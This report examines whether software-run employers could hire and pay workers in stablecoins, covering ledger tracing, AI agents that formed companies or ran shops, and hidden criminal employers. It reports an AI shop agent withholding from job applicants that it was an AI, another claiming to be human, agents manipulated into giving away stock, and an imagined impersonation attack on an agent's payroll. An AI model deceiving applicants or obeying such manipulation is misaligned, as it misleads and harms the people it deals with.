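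One owner can use many addresses, so analysts try to group addresses by owner. A Bitcoin transaction can spend money from several addresses at once and needs a valid signature for each, so analysts usually assume that one owner controls them all. This assumption is wrong for a coinjoin, a transaction that several people build together. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has only one sender, so analysts look for other clues, such as two addresses that got the ether for their fees from the same place.

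Payments can also be traced through exchanges. An exchange typically gives Luis a personal deposit address and later moves his tokens from there to one of its main wallets. An analyst who recognizes the main wallet can infer that the deposit address belongs to one of the exchange's customers, and so knows which exchange to ask about him.

These methods work on a large scale. In June 2025 the US government sought forfeiture of more than $225.3 million in cryptocurrency that investigators had linked to investment scams through blockchain analysis and other techniques, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against $225M in Funds*. The network involved had made hundreds of thousands of transactions, according to FinCEN and OFAC.

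Tracing stolen money is easier than recovering it. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI reported that some of the money had already been converted to bitcoin and other assets at thousands of addresses, and it asked private companies for help. *StableAML* notes that criminals respond to freezes by sending money through more wallets, and each extra wallet makes it less certain that the same person still owns the money.

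### What a payroll looks like

Wages leave an unusually regular pattern. *Conditions of Full Disclosure* (2017) studied payments on the Bitcoin ledger, starting with an address belonging to a worker called Alice. She received money at regular intervals from the same address, which the study treated as a strong sign of wages. From the paying address's other payments, the study derived a general rule. If an address pays many others at regular intervals, in amounts within a consistent range, it is probably connected to an organization, and the recipients are probably its employees.

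The payer, "Bob & Company", mostly paid one address per transaction, so the pattern didn't depend on batch payments. The sums didn't have to look like salaries either. One payment, from August 2016, was about 0.0024 bitcoin, then worth roughly $1.40. But the study started from one known worker, so it is weak evidence of how often the rule would be wrong about people not already known to be workers. Bitcoin mining pools, lenders paying interest and companies paying commissions also send similar amounts to many people on a schedule.

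Even a fairly accurate rule for detecting payrolls could produce mostly false alarms, because payrolls are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of every million active paying addresses are payrolls, and that a rule catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Per million addresses, it would flag 900 payrolls and 4,995 other addresses, so only about 15% of the flagged addresses would be payrolls.

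Shelfworks would stand out more than most because it makes 1,000 equal payments on the same day each month, largely to the same addresses, which few other businesses do. If it paid by the job, as software hiring people for short tasks probably would, its payments would look more like those of an online marketplace.

Recognizing a payroll also doesn't reveal whether anything is wrong with it. Most employers who pay in stablecoins presumably have human managers, and the ledger doesn't show which ones don't. *StableAML* tries to detect wallets involved in laundering, fraud or sanctions violations, and an employer run by software could operate openly without doing any of these.

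### From an address to a name

Tracing can connect Shelfworks's address to Luis's address, and Luis's address to an exchange. The ledger doesn't contain either name, so investigators have to get Luis's name from a firm that has it on record, such as the exchange that checked his identity or the company that issued his card.

Investigators can also trace the employer's funds back to their source. Shelfworks needed ether to pay its first network fees. If Dana bought that ether through her own exchange account, the exchange can identify her years later. Investigators would then know who founded Shelfworks, but she may have left and may no longer control anything.

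If an open employer is a Wyoming DAO, its articles contain its smart contract's address, so an investigator who recognized that address on the ledger could find the company's legal name without asking an exchange. The gaps in Wyoming's records limit what the investigator could learn beyond that.

### How the chance of a report grows with the workforce

Each additional worker makes it more likely that someone will notice the employer. An exchange might question a deposit, or a fitter might complain to a labor inspector. To show the effect of workforce size, we can assume that each worker has a 0.01% chance each month of causing somebody to report the employer to the authorities. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the real rate.

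The chance that a given worker causes no report in a given month is then 0.9999. Ten workers over a year make 120 worker-months, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9999^120, or about 1.2%. With 1,000 workers, or 12,000 worker-months, the chance rises to about 70%. The table shows how the result changes if the assumed rate is ten times lower or higher.

| Workers | Rate of 0.001% a month | Rate of 0.01% a month | Rate of 0.1% a month |
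|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The result depends almost entirely on the number of workers multiplied by the rate, so uncertainty about the rate matters a great deal. FinCEN and OFAC say that FinCEN received about 63,400 suspicious activity reports mentioning stablecoins between January 2015 and November 2025. That isn't many for nearly eleven years, and it suggests that the rate for small, regular wages could be well below 0.01%, although nobody knows how many wage payments to compare the reports with.

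The calculation also treats every worker-month as independent, which is clearly wrong. Suppose the fitters fall into groups of 20 who use the same exchange, and each month the exchange reports either all 20 or none. Each fitter still has a 0.01% chance of being reported, but there are only 600 group-months in a year, so the chance of at least one report falls from 70% to about 6%. Any reports would arrive 20 at a time, though, and 20 reports about one employer are much harder to ignore.

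Size also works against the employer, because a large payroll is easier to spot on the ledger and workers who know each other can compare notes about a boss nobody has met. If growing to 1,000 workers doubled the rate to 0.02%, the chance of a report within a year would be about 91%. The rate could also jump after a news story or a late payday, when hundreds of people would start asking questions at once.

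A report might not lead to an investigation, and an investigation might not find anyone. If only one report in 50 led to an investigation (another assumption), the yearly chance of an investigation with 1,000 independent workers would be about 2.4%, a much weaker deterrent than the 70% chance of a report. Neither risk matters much to an open employer, which has already disclosed that software runs it. A concealed employer's risk accumulates over time, and does so faster as it hires more workers.

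### Tokens that no issuer can freeze

A payroll in bitcoin or ether would avoid the issuer's blacklist, because neither has an issuer, but payments could still be frozen or reversed. After the Binance theft, a security council that can make emergency changes to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,425 ether worth about $19 million, according to Daodu. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that reversed a theft from TheDAO. Both were responses to large thefts, and nobody is likely to rewrite a ledger over a dispute about a small job such as fitting shelves.

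The bigger drawback is ether's unstable price. Ether was worth about $2,217 at the time of the Arbitrum freeze and $1,703 on 26 November. If Luis had received $1,500 in ether at the end of October and saved it, he would have had about $1,152 four weeks later, less than a month's pay at the federal minimum wage. If Shelfworks had held a $1.5 million treasury in ether over the same period, it would have lost almost $350,000 and been unable to pay about 230 of its 1,000 fitters.

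Shelfworks could convert its money into ether just before payday, and Luis could sell the ether as soon as it arrived. That would limit the losses, but it would add a trade at each end, and Shelfworks would still have to keep its money in something between paydays. If that was USDC, the issuer could freeze it.

Some dollar-pegged tokens have no company that can block an address. Programs issue them, usually against deposits of other cryptocurrency or by adjusting the supply to hold the price steady. These tokens are a small part of the market, and some have failed. TerraUSD, the largest that relied on adjusting supply, fell from a dollar to a few cents in May 2022. A worker who had kept their savings in it would have lost nearly everything, with no issuer to redeem the tokens.

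Payments in any of these tokens are just as easy to read on the public ledger, and most workers would still have to sell the tokens for ordinary money. An exchange can refuse a bitcoin deposit or freeze the customer's account as easily as it can with USDC.

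## AI agents that have opened accounts and hired people

Shelfworks is invented, but since at least February 2026 real AI agents have been applying for bank accounts, offering money for errands and recruiting shop staff. Humans helped in all of these cases, though it is sometimes hard to tell how much. The kind of help also matters, because more capable software might not need a human to remind it about a late employee, but it would still need one to show a bank a passport.

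### Manfred's company

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio as evidence. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports that ClawBank also claimed Manfred had a tax number from the IRS, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

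A post in Manfred's name boasted of all this and added "I do not need permission to exist", according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. The wallet needed no one's permission, but the tax number and the bank account did, and both normally require the name of a human who controls the company.

ClawBank's own software probably handled most of the steps in forming the company. According to the personal blog Rentier Digital, that software can respond to an agent's request by forming an LLC in any US state, getting it a tax number and opening a dollar account. If so, Manfred may have done little more than decide to send the request. The blog also mentions that Justice Conder, who developed Manfred, filled in a form. Conder claimed only that, "to the company's knowledge", no AI agent had previously started and completed the formation of its own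 company.

It is unclear whose name is on the tax and bank filings. If both filings were truthful, Aineko LLC had a human controller, and Conder is the obvious guess. Or the bank's customer may be a payment firm that lets Manfred use part of its account, in which case the bank may have identified the people behind that firm instead. If nobody named a human anywhere, somebody broke the rules, and the case would be evidence of a failed check, not of a new legal status for software.

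Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said on 9 March that AI agents can't open bank accounts because they fail know-your-customer checks. Rentier Digital compares this claim with the account that ClawBank announced for Manfred 53 days later. Both can be true, because an agent that can't pass the check can still use an account for which somebody else has passed it.

### Meow's division of labor

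Meow, a financial technology company, sells much the same arrangement but is open about the human's role. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* describes a single process that starts when the customer pastes a short instruction into an AI model such as Claude. The agent then forms the company, applies for the tax number and completes the bank's application. A person still has to verify their identity, after which the agent runs the account.

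*Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, by Meow investor Archetype, gives examples of what a customer can ask an agent to do: create a virtual card with a $500 monthly limit, wire $12,000 to a supplier, upload tax forms or send 5,000 USDC to a wallet. Archetype doesn't expect the Federal Reserve to recognize agents as financial actors in their own right soon, so the account belongs to the customer's company and the agent works within limits the customer sets.

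This arrangement suits an open employer quite well. Dana could pass the identity check for Shelfworks, connect an agent and let it pay the fitters in dollars or USDC. She would be a genuine control person if she understood the business, set the agent's limits and could shut it out of the account. The bank and anyone who later investigated the payroll would know her name.

Spending limits become less useful as a payroll grows. A $500 monthly card limit caps losses at $500 a month, but a limit high enough for Shelfworks to pay its fitters $1.5 million would also allow a $1.5 million mistake. Dana would do better to cap each payment at $1,500 and approve every new recipient herself, but with 1,000 fitters she would soon be tempted to let the agent approve recipients instead.

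The process doesn't require her to keep paying attention after the first day, so it would work equally well for someone who only lent their name to the company.

### How an agent holds money

An agent can skip the application by using a self-custodial wallet, because a program can generate the secret key and sign payments with it. The key normally sits in a separate signing program, which the agent calls to make a payment. The AI model doesn't usually hold the key itself, because any secret in the text it reads or writes could leak into an email or a customer chat. Whoever runs the computer can usually copy the key, rewrite the agent's instructions or shut the system down. If Dana rents the server that runs Shelfworks's agent, she can take the treasury at any time, even if she describes the wallet as belonging to the agent.

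She could give up some of that power. Special hardware can generate a key and sign with it without revealing it, so even the machine's owner can't copy it. Dana could still unplug the machine, and the hosting company could too if nobody paid the bill. More cautious owners keep more control by putting the money in a smart contract with two keys. The agent can use its key to spend up to $200 a day, for example, while the owner can use the other key to raise the limit or replace the agent.

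An agent can receive money from human customers in the same way as any other business that accepts stablecoins. It can also sell to other agents. Coinbase introduced a method for this in 2025 called x402, after a code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required". Suppose one agent sells weather data to another:

1. The buyer's agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, a price and a wallet address.
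3. The buyer's agent signs a payment in USDC and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server, or a firm working for it, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and sends the data.

The price can be a cent or less, which is impractical on a credit card because the fee would be larger than the sale. Neither agent needs an account with the other.

An agent selling data at one cent per sale would need 150,000 sales a month to cover one fitter's monthly pay of $1,500. Paying 1,000 fitters would take 150 million sales a month, or about 58 every second, and the agent would need more to cover its own computing costs. An agent that sold something people want installed, repaired or delivered could earn the same money from far fewer customers, but most of those customers would want to pay by card.

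Totals for payments between agents can be misleading. The ledger doesn't record whether a person or a program signed a transaction, so anyone counting has to infer it from the type of payment. One person can also run two agents that pay each other. If they pass the same dollar between them 1,000 times, the ledger shows $1,000 of trade, although neither agent has earned anything. The money agents keep after their costs would be a better measure, but very few owners have a reason to publish it.

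Manfred's owner hoped to earn money by trading. CoinDesk's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* describes an agent that was designed to trade cryptocurrencies and can manage staff. According to ZippFeed's *An AI agent just incorporated itself, opened a bank account*, Conder said that it could already transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies, convert its holdings into stablecoins and move money to its bank account, and that full trading would follow by the end of the month. These statements describe what the software could do and don't report any profits. Trading is also a poor basis for a payroll, since the fitters would expect their wages even after a losing month.

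### Agents that give things away

To hold money safely, an agent must also refuse people who ask for it without a good reason. Some of the best evidence comes from shops set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. In Project Vend, its experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

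Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage to an agent that ran a vending machine in their office. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They were trying to break it, and the loss was some snacks. A similar attack on Shelfworks would be a polite message in Luis's name asking the agent to send his wages to a new wallet address. If the agent complied, nobody could reverse the payment, and Shelfworks would still owe Luis $1,500.

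Claudius improved with a newer model and better tools in the second phase of Project Vend. Revenue rose, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic still recorded what The Next Web describes as concerning naivety about contracts, security threats and imposters. An employer can survive some bad inventory purchases, but trusting imposters is a much worse fault in an agent with sole control of the payroll.

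### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, after building it in a day and a half with the help of AI, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills, location and hourly rate in profiles. AI agents search these profiles through a software connection and assign tasks, and workers receive stablecoins when they finish. The Decoder covered the launch and described the site as probably a joke, though one that pointed to a real limitation of AI.

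Some of the early tasks advertised the idea of AI agents hiring people. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Another offered $5 for photographs. These are real offers of money for physical work, but they don't show that agents had much ordinary business to get done.

More than 130 people signed up on the first night, and the founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the claim later passed 70,000, while researchers found only 83 visible profiles. The site may have shown only some of its profiles, so the true number of workers could be higher than 83. Landes puts the number of connected agents at 70. If that figure and the claimed 70,000 users are both right, there were about 1,000 registered humans for every agent.

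Workers were clearly easier to find than jobs. A $40 job collecting a package from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. It is unclear why. The agent may have failed to choose an applicant, or its owner may have lost interest.

In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who had previously sold snacks, worked cash registers and donated plasma for money earned nothing in two days on the site. This is one person's experience from the site's first fortnight, so it can't show what workers earned later in the year. It is consistent with the unfinished errand, and both are better evidence than the sign-ups, because registering as a worker is free and carries no commitment. For an employer that wants to pay people at scale, the useful number is how many tasks workers completed and were paid for.

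The site's language also makes it harder to tell who is paying. RentAHuman describes agents as hiring and managing workers, and JURIST objects that this avoids the question of who intended to be bound by the contract. Even if whoever set the agent to work owes the money, a worker owed $40 would have to find them first, and hardly anyone would bother for that amount. A larger employer that bought labor in thousands of small tasks could owe a lot in total without owing any one worker enough to sue over.

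### Luna's shop

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood, is the best-documented case of an AI agent hiring staff. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

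Luna also recruited staff by advertising on the job site Indeed and interviewing applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that it had hired three people by the time of the dismissal, at least one of them part-time. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs also runs, an agent posted listings, screened CVs, interviewed people and made offers without help.

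Some applicants didn't know they were being interviewed by an AI, because Luna didn't always disclose this unless they asked. According to The Next Web, Luna said that mentioning it in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That may well be true, but it is a reason to tell applicants before the interview, since they can't object to something they don't know about.

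Andon Labs, not Luna, is the staff's legal employer. It gives them guaranteed pay and full legal protection so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though its launch post added "For now". In an interview with Sherwood News, however, Luna claimed to "own and operate" the shop and called the people at Andon Labs a board of advisers.

The distinction would matter in a dispute about pay. Luna negotiates salaries, according to TechFeed. SFist, a San Francisco news site, said in an April headline that Luna was paying female employees less. With so few workers, a pay gap could have an innocent explanation, such as experience. But if it was unlawful, the employees would have a claim against a company with an address, a bank account and human managers, whether Luna or a person had proposed the salaries.

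Luna's role looks a lot like the AI manager that Delaware's draft bill would recognize. But Andon Market doesn't need a new kind of company, because an ordinary one has delegated the decisions to Luna. According to Luna's account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, it makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and asks its "Board" when a tool breaks or it is uncertain about strategy.

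### Whether the shop could pay its own staff

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. They were right. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that the $100,000 had fallen to $61,186 by August, a loss of about $7,800 a month over five months. This exceeded the minimum cost of two full-time workers, which was about $6,600 a month at San Francisco's minimum wage of $19.18 an hour when the shop opened.

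The shop's losses may not have slowed since its early months, even though those included the expense of fitting it out. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from 2 December, shows a figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet, but it isn't clear what the figure is. If it is the remaining balance, the shop has lost nearly $10,000 a month since August and will run out of money before spring.

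Many new shops run by humans also lose money, and Andon Labs never expected this one to make a profit. But some of the losses came from mistakes that few human managers would make. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. When two doctors visited in June to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

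The missing sale may be more relevant to large employers than the toilet covers. A competent person was in the shop with customers who wanted to pay, but only the software had the authority to take payment, and it had become unavailable. If Shelfworks's agent went offline in the same way, 1,000 fitters could be stuck in customers' kitchens with nobody to approve a replacement bracket.

### The dismissal

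On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. To the lab's knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before.

Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote a handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexplained late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal after further ones, according to TechFeed. It then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals, and once the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. LobsterBlog reports that Luna replied "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals across the staff.

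*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides the employee's lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its approval, and the employee bought them anyway. On another day, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

A staff member at Andon Labs asked Luna to check its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the Andon Labs staff member told Luna the employee had already received warnings, and that Luna agreed to dismissal after more prompting. Luna had apparently forgotten both the warnings and the handbook. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation, and one of them told the employee, because Luna thought a conversation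 would be best. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

Headlines about an AI firing a human overstate Luna's role. Luna recommended the firing, but only after a human raised the issue, supplied a missing fact and kept asking until its answer changed. Andon Labs was open about this. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the lab admitting that this was a single case, and Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

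One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, with a boss who was "a damn near non-entity". He was more concerned that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable, and in August the staff had more to fear from the shop closing than from a harsh manager. Barmann reports that Petersson worries later models will pursue their goals more ruthlessly, and a manager that remembered every late arrival would feel different to work for.

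Andon Market had three workers, and one of them needed human attention several times within a few months. Three workers are far too few to estimate a rate. But if only one worker in 100 caused a similar problem each month, Shelfworks would have ten cases a month, and someone would have to notice that the software had missed them.

### Ability and identity

| Case | What the AI agent did | What humans did | Whom somebody identified | Employer in law |
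|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manfred | By ClawBank's account, formed a company and got a tax number, bank account and wallet | Built the agent; Conder filled in a form | Unclear, though the tax and bank rules each require an individual | Aineko LLC, if it hires anyone |
| Meow | Completes the applications and runs the account | Verify their identity and set spending limits | The person who controls the customer's company | The customer's company |
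| RentAHuman | Posts tasks and pays in stablecoins | Set the agent to work; do the task | Nobody through the payment alone; the worker, on cashing out at an exchange | Usually whoever set the agent to work, if the worker is an employee at all |
| Andon Market | Recruited and managed staff, recommended a dismissal | Signed the lease, employed the staff, prompted and carried out the dismissal | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | Andon Labs |

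Evidence about how well AI agents manage people will go out of date quickly. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. By December the shop's tablet showed Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. A better model or filing system could largely fix faults like forgetting a handbook, so Luna's struggles managing three people in the summer of 2026 don't show that software can't manage a workforce.

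Better models won't change the evidence about identity in the same way. An agent could pass a bank's identity check only if the law changed or a human was willing to be named. If ClawBank's description of Manfred's bank account is accurate, the account is evidence that such a human is easy to find.

Identity checks could still become less informative as agents improve. Humans are clearly in control at Andon Market, partly because Luna keeps needing them. If an agent ran a shop for a year without a reminder, the person named on its bank account might have nothing left to do.

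None of these agents has operated entirely without human help. Luna started with $100,000 of someone else's money, and Manfred started with software its developer had built for the purpose. A stronger test would be an agent that paid for its own computing, earned enough to pay its workers and kept operating after its founder left. The people behind these projects all wanted publicity. Anyone who built an employer to avoid identification would want to avoid it, so the lack of a well-publicized example is only weak evidence that none exists.

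## Concealed employers that already pay in cryptocurrency

Some employers that hide who runs them have already hired large numbers of strangers online and paid them in cryptocurrency. These are criminal or hostile organizations run by humans, so they can't show that software could do the same. But they are probably the best available evidence on whether people will work for a boss they can't identify, and on how such employers get caught.

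### Drug couriers in Russia

Most people who buy illegal drugs in Russia order them online, usually pay in cryptocurrency and collect the package from a hiding place nearby. *Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes the workforce behind these sales. A few large marketplaces host thousands of drug shops, which hire couriers to hide the packages, and the couriers don't know who owns the shop they work for.

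Hydra, the largest of these marketplaces, ran from 2015 until April 2022. By the end it had at least 4,500 active shops, which employed tens of thousands of couriers and online staff, an average of somewhere between 4 and 20 people per shop. One owner told Daly and Shortis that he had 40 couriers in two cities and a handful of other staff. Another claimed 300 employees and a management team of 15. These claims are hard to verify, and even the larger shop would be less than a third the size of Shelfworks.

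The total may also be less impressive than it looks, because many of the tens of thousands of couriers seem to have worked part-time or for a short while. Daly and Shortis cite a study that found adverts for more than 417,000 hidden packages across Russia in April 2020, and a former courier told them that couriers could hide 10 to 15 a day. At that rate, a courier working 20 days a month would hide 200 to 300 packages, so about 1,400 to 2,100 full-time couriers could have hidden them all. However, the figures come from different years, and the study may have missed some packages.

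Couriers earned about $8.50 to $10.70 per package. The former courier said it was easy to make about $535 a week, more than double the average Russian wage. But few stayed long. The owner with 40 couriers said only one of the people who had worked for him a year earlier was still there. If he had 40 couriers then too, about 26% of them left each month, and he had to hire about 11 replacements a month to stay the same size. At that rate, Shelfworks would need about 265 new fitters every month.

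Most couriers for these shops must pay a deposit or send a copy of an identity document before they start, but nobody tells them who their employer is. Because the shops can't go to court over theft, they hire enforcers to beat couriers suspected of stealing, and the identity documents help the enforcers find those couriers.

Police mostly catch the couriers, who carry drugs in public. According to a lawyer's analysis of official statistics, more than half of the people convicted of drug trafficking in Russia are aged 18 to 25. One shop owner estimated that police close five or six shops a year, out of thousands, and almost never arrest the owners. Other interviewees said that shops often bribe police and that officers can meet their arrest targets by arresting only couriers. The shops therefore probably survive partly because enforcement is poor, and a similar employer might not last as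 long elsewhere.

Hydra closed when German police, working with US agencies, seized its servers. A Russian court later sentenced its suspected founder to life in prison and 15 accomplices to between 8 and 23 years, according to The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace*. Prosecutors didn't publicly connect the case to Hydra, but Russian state-run media did, citing anonymous officials. By then, several new marketplaces had taken over Hydra's business. The UN drugs and crime office's page *Dark Web* lists the four largest in the world in 2025, all of which mainly serve Russian speakers. Couriers who worked for Hydra could soon find the same job at another marketplace.

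This evidence applies much more to cryptocurrency pay in general than to stablecoins. *Top Russian Darknet Markets*, by the blockchain analysis firm Global Ledger, reports that more than $1.85 billion in bitcoin moved through five Russian marketplaces between January and September 2025, while only two independent sellers showed any use of the stablecoin USDT. The firm traced some of the bitcoin to at least 20 exchanges, so even this trade depends partly on exchanges.

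### People recruited for sabotage

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for Russian intelligence have used messaging apps to recruit strangers in Europe for arson, vandalism and surveillance. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, cites a count of 34 arson or serious sabotage incidents in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and two in 2022. The numbers are much higher in Ukraine, where the security service has recorded more than 1,400 crimes commissioned by Russia since 2023, about 800 of them in 2025, according to The Insider. These are counts of incidents, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count of recruits.

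RUSI's paper, which draws on a November 2025 workshop of police, researchers and journalists, describes offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for crimes as serious as murder. Many recruits never got what they were promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania received a used car but not the €10,000 he was offered. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland, so people seem willing to take the risk even though the payer often cheats them.

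An employer that needs each recruit only once loses little by cheating them. But Shelfworks needs Luis to return next week, and he would tell the other fitters if it didn't pay him.

Cryptocurrency was the most common form of payment, but recruits could not always convert it to cash easily. A Canadian teenager who received about $600 in bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland had to travel there from Denmark to cash it. In another case, three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence each received about $1,000 in USDT from a single broker's wallet. Analysts traced the money to a common source, and RUSI suggests that monitoring such a wallet could reveal new recruits before they act. So far, authorities have typically identified the payers' wallets only after making arrests.

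Supervision was also a problem. Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, contract saboteurs fuel propaganda about a pro-Moscow resistance* describes a recruit who sent his handler a video of a small fire he had started. The handler complained that it was barely smouldering and that they wouldn't get paid for it. As in Buterin's website contract, somebody has to judge the work. A handler in another country can do this when a short video shows the result, but video is a poor way to check other work, such as whether a wall is structurally sound.

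The handlers' results were often bad. An Estonian expert quoted in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, called the recruitment "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed, though each costs very little. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, Russia gains scale and saves money by using amateurs but loses competence. That trade is reasonable for an organization trying to spread fear, since even a failed attack can do that, but it would ruin a business whose customers expect working shelves.

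The recruiting also relied on people. Officials quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) said that former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group, who had experience signing up poor men to fight in Ukraine, did some of it.

Iran has recruited people in Israel in a similar way. In October 2024 Israeli police and the Shin Bet security service accused seven Israelis of taking several hundred thousand dollars from Iran to carry out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing military bases.

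### North Korean IT workers

In the North Korean case, the workers are concealed and the employers are ordinary companies. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs under false or stolen identities and keeps most of their wages. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, these schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024.

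A UN expert panel estimated in 2024 that there were roughly 4,000 workers, about 3,000 of them outside North Korea. Dividing $800 million by 4,000 gives $200,000 each, which is a lot for one IT job. Probably some workers held several jobs at once, or there were more workers than the panel estimated. The total may also include money from extortion, since the Treasury says some workers steal data and demand payment for it.

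These workers need other people to handle their money. The Treasury's March 2026 announcement names the head of a Vietnamese company who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That is about $1.25 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the 2024 total, so there must be many more facilitators or other routes for the money. It also describes a man who probably let a sanctioned North Korean use his identity to open bank accounts. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Front Companies Laundering Proceeds from Cybercrime* describes two North Korean bankers who helped manage funds, including about $5.3 million in cryptocurrency.

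In June 2025 the US Justice Department went to court to claim about $7.7 million in cryptocurrency linked to these workers. It said employers had paid some of them in stablecoins such as USDC and USDT.

The schemes have lasted for years. One group of freelancers in Laos dates back to at least 2023, according to the Treasury, and the Treasury was still adding people to the sanctions list in 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists three earlier rounds of sanctions in July and August 2025. US authorities have also prosecuted people in the United States who helped, including an Arizona woman whom a court sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped North Koreans work at more than 300 US companies, in a scheme that earned more than $17 million.

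This weakens the reassuring finding that an exchange at least identifies the worker who cashes out stablecoin wages, because the verified name on file may belong to someone who lent their identity or had it stolen. It also weakens the argument that hidden working relationships are possible only for short errands. Software development is skilled work, and some of these people spent months dealing with colleagues who didn't know who they were.

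### What the human organizers did

All three operations had human organizers, and some of their work would be easy to automate. In a drug shop, "operators" work from home, assigning tasks to couriers, taking orders and handling complaints. An AI agent could do most of that already. It also wouldn't steal for personal gain, whereas one former operator admitted secretly taking extra commission from his shop.

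Replacing these people would leave investigators with fewer people to arrest or persuade to cooperate. Daly and Shortis note that when police catch a carrier, who moves drugs between regions, they can take over the deliveries and use them to catch other staff. Police could still do this if the manager were a program, because the carrier would still be human. But no arrest would lead them to a manager who could trade information for a shorter sentence.

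The employer's advantage is limited because a program has to keep records of its workers, and police who seized its server might find all the records at once. The hardest jobs in these organizations also depended on personal trust or physical force. Shops often picked their most reliable couriers to look after larger stocks, and made them pay large deposits. An AI agent might learn to judge reliability from a worker's record, but none of these organizations has tested whether workers would accept its judgment or how it would deal with a thief.

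### From errands to a factory

If Shelfworks now wanted to make its own shelves with 1,000 workers at one site, employing them would be very different from employing a network of couriers.

| | Drug couriers | Sabotage recruits | North Korean IT workers | Shelf factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do workers need to meet? | No | Rarely | No, they work remotely | Yes, every day |
| How long does one task take? | Minutes | Hours or days | Weeks or months | The work never really ends |
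| What does losing one worker cost? | A few packages | Very little | One salary | Training and lost production |
| What can one worker reveal? | Hiding places and messages | Messages and a payment | Colleagues and helpers | The site and everyone on it |
| Who supplies the premises? | Nobody, for most couriers | Nobody | Usually the worker or a helper | A landlord or builder |

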